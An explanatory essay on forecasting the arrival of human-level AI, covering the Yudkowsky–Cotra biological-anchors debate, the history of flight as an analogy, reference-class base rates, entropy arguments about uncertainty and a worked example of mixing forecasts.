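Physical computing and algorithms have contributed more equally to recent AI growth than Shulman's reply suggests. If each year physical computing grows 3.6-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient, computing accounts for 54% of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. If algorithms become six times as efficient, computing's share is 42%. Shulman was right that a forecast needs a good model of computing, but a forecast that treats algorithms as a minor correction will be badly wrong.

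Christiano's main reply was to ask for an alternative that had worked better, and Yudkowsky's own early forecasts don't suggest he had one. In 1999 he gave 2020 as the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to surpass people, and he once painted "Singularity 2005" on a T-shirt. Christiano thought Moravec's 1988 view was more reasonable than Yudkowsky's view ten years later. Yudkowsky now advises people not to expect useful information about timing until about two years before AI arrives. He may be right, but people choosing a career or a research programme still have to act on a rough probability.

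Even the best available method may justify only a small change in a forecast. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to AI arriving around 2050, and a model then points to that date. If the model would do so 60% of the time when the date was right and 40% of the time when it was wrong, they should raise their estimate only to 27%. If the model would point to 2050 whether or not that date was right, they should stay at 20%, however poor the other methods are.

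Karnofsky replied that Yudkowsky was attacking assumptions Cotra had not made. Her report did not assume that developers would still use 2020 methods. She argued that by the time anyone could afford to build transformative AI by the expensive route she described, somebody would probably have built it by that route or a cheaper one. Karnofsky therefore read her estimate mainly as a rough limit on how late transformative AI was likely to arrive.

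He was right about what the report assumes. But Cotra also thought some obstacles would cause delays, and she offered her probabilities as a rough central estimate. A reader who takes 2052 as a late limit should expect AI before then, which is close to what Yudkowsky argued. The limit also holds only if the expensive route would work, which nobody has tested.

The argument was still going in December 2025, when Yudkowsky posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He argued that Open Philanthropy and its allies had reached bad forecasts through invalid reasoning and let those forecasts control funding, citing Cotra's thirty-year median as his example. A commenter recalled that Cotra's was the only Open Philanthropy model with a median of about thirty years. Of Davidson's two later models, the one based on general base rates gave much later dates, and the 2023 one gave much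 earlier dates. The commenter also doubted that the dates had much effect on grants for technical research, because funders usually focus on cases where AI comes soon.

### The parallel with flight

Inventors of flying machines were in a similar position to AI researchers. Birds proved that flight was possible, and engineers could measure one important resource, an engine's power relative to its weight. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Kokotajlo used this parallel to argue that the brain's complexity, mystery and efficiency are weak reasons to expect a long wait for AI. Birds are also complex and efficient, and inventors built aeroplanes without fully understanding birds. On this view, once engines were powerful enough, inventors could work out the rest by trial and error, and AI researchers may be able to do the same with enough computing power.

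The history of flight supports part of this. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903 with a 12-horsepower engine that weighed about 80 kilograms. It produced about 110 watts per kilogram, similar to a bird's flight muscles in steady flight. A forecast that aeroplanes would arrive once engines matched birds' flight muscles in power per kilogram would have been about right.

But other inventors had enough power and failed. Hiram Maxim's steam-driven machine had nearly three times as much power for its total weight as the Wrights' aeroplane. It briefly lifted off its track in 1894 but could not fly under control. Samuel Langley's machine weighed about the same as the Wrights' and had more than four times the power, but it crashed into the Potomac River nine days before they flew. The Wrights had spent years testing gliders and wing shapes, and had learned how to steer. Their knowledge lowered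 the power they needed, as Yudkowsky's formula would suggest. A forecaster who looked only at engines could have expected flight about ten years too early.

People also predicted that flight would come much later than it did. Wilbur Wright later admitted telling his brother in 1901 that nobody would fly for fifty years. In October 1903, an editorial in The New York Times suggested, based on how long birds had taken to evolve wings, that inventors might need one to ten million years. The Wrights flew about ten weeks later. Forecasts based on biology can therefore be much too late as well as too early, especially if they assume that engineers have to repeat evolution's search.

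Flight is only one example, and people may choose it because it ended in success. A broader approach is to compare many machines with their natural counterparts. Cotra relied partly on such comparisons when she assumed that a machine would need about ten times as much computing as the brain. The reasoning is that if human designs trail natural ones by a similar factor in many fields, they may trail the brain by about the same factor.

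The factor depends heavily on what people measure, though. An Nvidia RTX 5090 performs about 10^14 operations per second on 575 watts. If the brain performs 10^15 on 20 watts, the card performs about 1/300 as many operations per watt. Yet it takes more than ten million steps in the time a fast neuron needs to fire once. Similarly, jacob_cannell pointed out that aeroplanes may use energy less efficiently than birds, but their engines and materials provide far more power. Natural designs also differ in quality. According to Yudkowsky, the enzyme that makes a cell's main fuel is close to 100% efficient, while the brain is nowhere near its physical limit.

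To make this approach convincing, researchers would have to choose the measures in advance, compare many more pairs, and check whether the gap closed at a similar rate in different fields between, say, 1950 and 2000. Until someone does that, the tenfold factor is a reasonable guess with little evidence for it.

### Which past cases to count

A reference class is the set of past cases that someone treats as similar enough to be informative about a new one. One simple way to turn it into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

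chance of success = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

Five brain-based forecasts of some ability have passed their dates: Turing's imitation game, Good's two dates, Moravec's ten-year plan and his household robots. None came true on time. The table shows how the choice of cases changes the result.

| Past cases counted | On time | Chance that the next date is met |
|---|---|---|
| The five forecasts and five discarded metaphors | 0 of 10 | 8% |
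| The five forecasts | 0 of 5 | 14% |
| One case for each forecaster | 0 of 3 | 20% |
| Only forecasts with an explicit model of computing growth | 0 of 2 | 25% |
| Hardware dates from the same tradition | 7 of 10 | 67% |

The first row is a mistake, because the metaphors included no dated forecasts. The second counts Good and Moravec twice each, although each man's two forecasts shared much of their reasoning. The fourth is closest to Cotra's method, but both of its cases come from Moravec, and one of them needed robot hands and batteries as well as computing. The last row is the right one for forecasting when a certain amount of computing will be affordable, but it is little help in predicting what people will be able to do with it.

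The low figures also depend on when people count, because any forecast date that passes before human-level AI arrives is a miss. Four brain-based forecasts with later dates are still open, two by Moravec and one each by Bostrom and Kurzweil. If all four came true, the record would be four correct out of nine, and the rule would give 45% instead of 14%.

With so few cases, it is more useful to ask why the earlier forecasts failed. Yudkowsky accepts that a new argument should be judged on its merits, and writes that old failures justify "defeasible skepticism, but not invincible skepticism", meaning doubt that a good enough argument can overcome. He thinks the failures still count against Cotra because she, too, compared a machine's use of resources with biology's. Her supporters can answer that she fixed one important fault in Moravec's method, which compared computers with the brain's running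 speed, by adding the much larger amount of computation needed for training.

That correction makes her forecast better than Moravec's, but both share the fault of having to assume that people would know how to turn a given amount of computing into human-level ability. Moravec's early failures are relevant to that assumption, but not to Cotra's estimate of chip prices, which forecasters have a good record of predicting.

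### Why doubt need not mean a later date

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, a character called Humbali argues that a less confident forecaster should always give a later date. Yudkowsky expects AI before 2050, so he puts more probability on each of the coming years than Cotra does. Humbali says that if Yudkowsky admits he might be wrong, he should spread his probability more widely, which would move his median later. Humbali supports this with entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is.

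Yudkowsky answers with an extreme case. People have existed for at least 50,000 years without building human-level AI, so someone might guess that it will take another 50,000. That forecast is extremely spread out, but it implies about a 99% chance that human-level AI will not arrive in the next thousand years, which most people would call very overconfident.

Nate Soares of MIRI argued in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that the right correction depends on the kind of mistake. A forecaster who misread some evidence should go back to the view they held before seeing it, and one who miscalculated should ask which way the error probably went. Soares thinks the most common mistake is to overlook possibilities, and even then people can often guess something about what they missed. For example, a forecaster who has considered only one way to build AI should expect some of the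 others to need less computing power. None of these corrections always makes the forecast date later.

Lukas Finnveden showed that a forecast can become both earlier and more spread out. Suppose someone gives AI a 10% chance of arriving in 2027 to 2036, 25% in 2037 to 2046, 40% in 2047 to 2056, and 25% in 2057 to 2066. Moving 15 percentage points from the third period to the first leaves 25% in each. The entropy rises from 1.86 bits to 2, the highest possible for four periods, and the median moves almost four years earlier from 2050.

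The mathematician David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, found a deeper problem with Humbali's argument. As Dalrymple explains, entropy has a definite value only after someone chooses a starting measure, which sets how much weight each stretch of time gets before any evidence comes in. If p(t) is the forecast and m(t) is the starting measure, then:

H = −∫ p(t) log[p(t) / m(t)] dt

The most uncertain forecast is the one that matches m, so it depends on the choice of m. Someone who gives equal weight to every year of the next thousand gets a median wait of 500 years and a 0.5% chance of AI within five. Someone who gives equal weight to waits of 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000 years, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each range, gets a median of about 32 years and a 23% chance within five. Both could claim to be as uncertain as possible. If the future has no end, giving every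 year equal weight does not produce a most uncertain forecast, because the probability can always be spread over more years.

Dalrymple also noted that a forecaster can keep the median at 2050 and raise the entropy without limit by spreading out only the half of the probability after 2050. Being less certain therefore doesn't determine whether the median should move earlier or later.

### A worked example

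The numbers in this example are illustrative, not a forecast of AI. A forecaster at the end of 2026 thinks effective compute must grow by about ten orders of magnitude to reach the threshold for human-level AI. Effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, or 0.4 orders of magnitude, so the gap takes 25 years to close. The error in the forecaster's estimate of the threshold follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, or 12.5 years of growth.

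AI has not yet arrived, so the forecaster can rule out the lowest 2% of thresholds, which computing has already passed. The median arrival date is then 2052, the same as Cotra's in *Biological Anchors*, and the chance of AI within five years is 3.3%.

A reader who only partly trusts this forecast can mix it with another one. If w is the weight on the brain-based forecast, then for any year:

P(AI by that year) = w × P(brain-based) + (1 − w) × P(alternative)

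The table uses two alternatives. In the fast one, AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year until it does, so the median arrival year is 2033. In the slow one, the yearly chance is 1%, and the median wait is 69 years.

| Weight on the brain-based forecast | Median, fast alternative | Within five years | Median, slow alternative | Within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2049 | 11% | 2054 | 3.6% |
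| 0.5 | 2042 | 22% | 2059 | 4.1% |
| 0.2 | 2035 | 33% | 2075 | 4.6% |

With equal weights and the fast alternative, for example, the chance within five years is half of 3.3% plus half of 41%, or 22%. The medians have to come from the combined distribution, because averaging the two medians at a weight of 0.2 would give 2087 for the slow alternative instead of the correct 2075.

Giving the brain-based forecast less weight moves the predicted date earlier or later, depending on what replaces it. With the slow alternative, the median moves later, but the chance of AI within five years rises slightly. This is because the slow alternative allows for a surprise in any year, while the brain-based forecaster is fairly sure that computing is still far below the threshold.

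The weights should also change as time passes. If a reader starts by weighting the brain-based forecast and the fast alternative equally, and AI has not arrived by the end of 2031, the weight on the brain-based forecast should rise to 62%. This is because the brain-based forecast gave a much higher probability to AI not arriving by then.

A reader who distrusts only the threshold estimate can widen its error instead. Doubling the standard deviation to ten orders of magnitude raises the chance of AI within five years from 3.3% to 6.3%, but also moves the median from 2052 to about 2057. The five-year chance rises because the wider curve includes more low thresholds that computing will soon reach. The median moves later because the curve also puts 16% of the probability on thresholds that computing has already passed, and ruling those out leaves more of the remaining probability on high thresholds.

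Correcting an assumption known to be wrong is better than giving the whole forecast less weight. Raising the growth rate from 2.5-fold to 10.7-fold a year, the rate implied by Epoch AI's data, moves the median from 2052 to 2036 and raises the chance within five years to 15%. In Cotra's case the date would move even earlier, because faster growth since 2020 would already have closed part of the gap.
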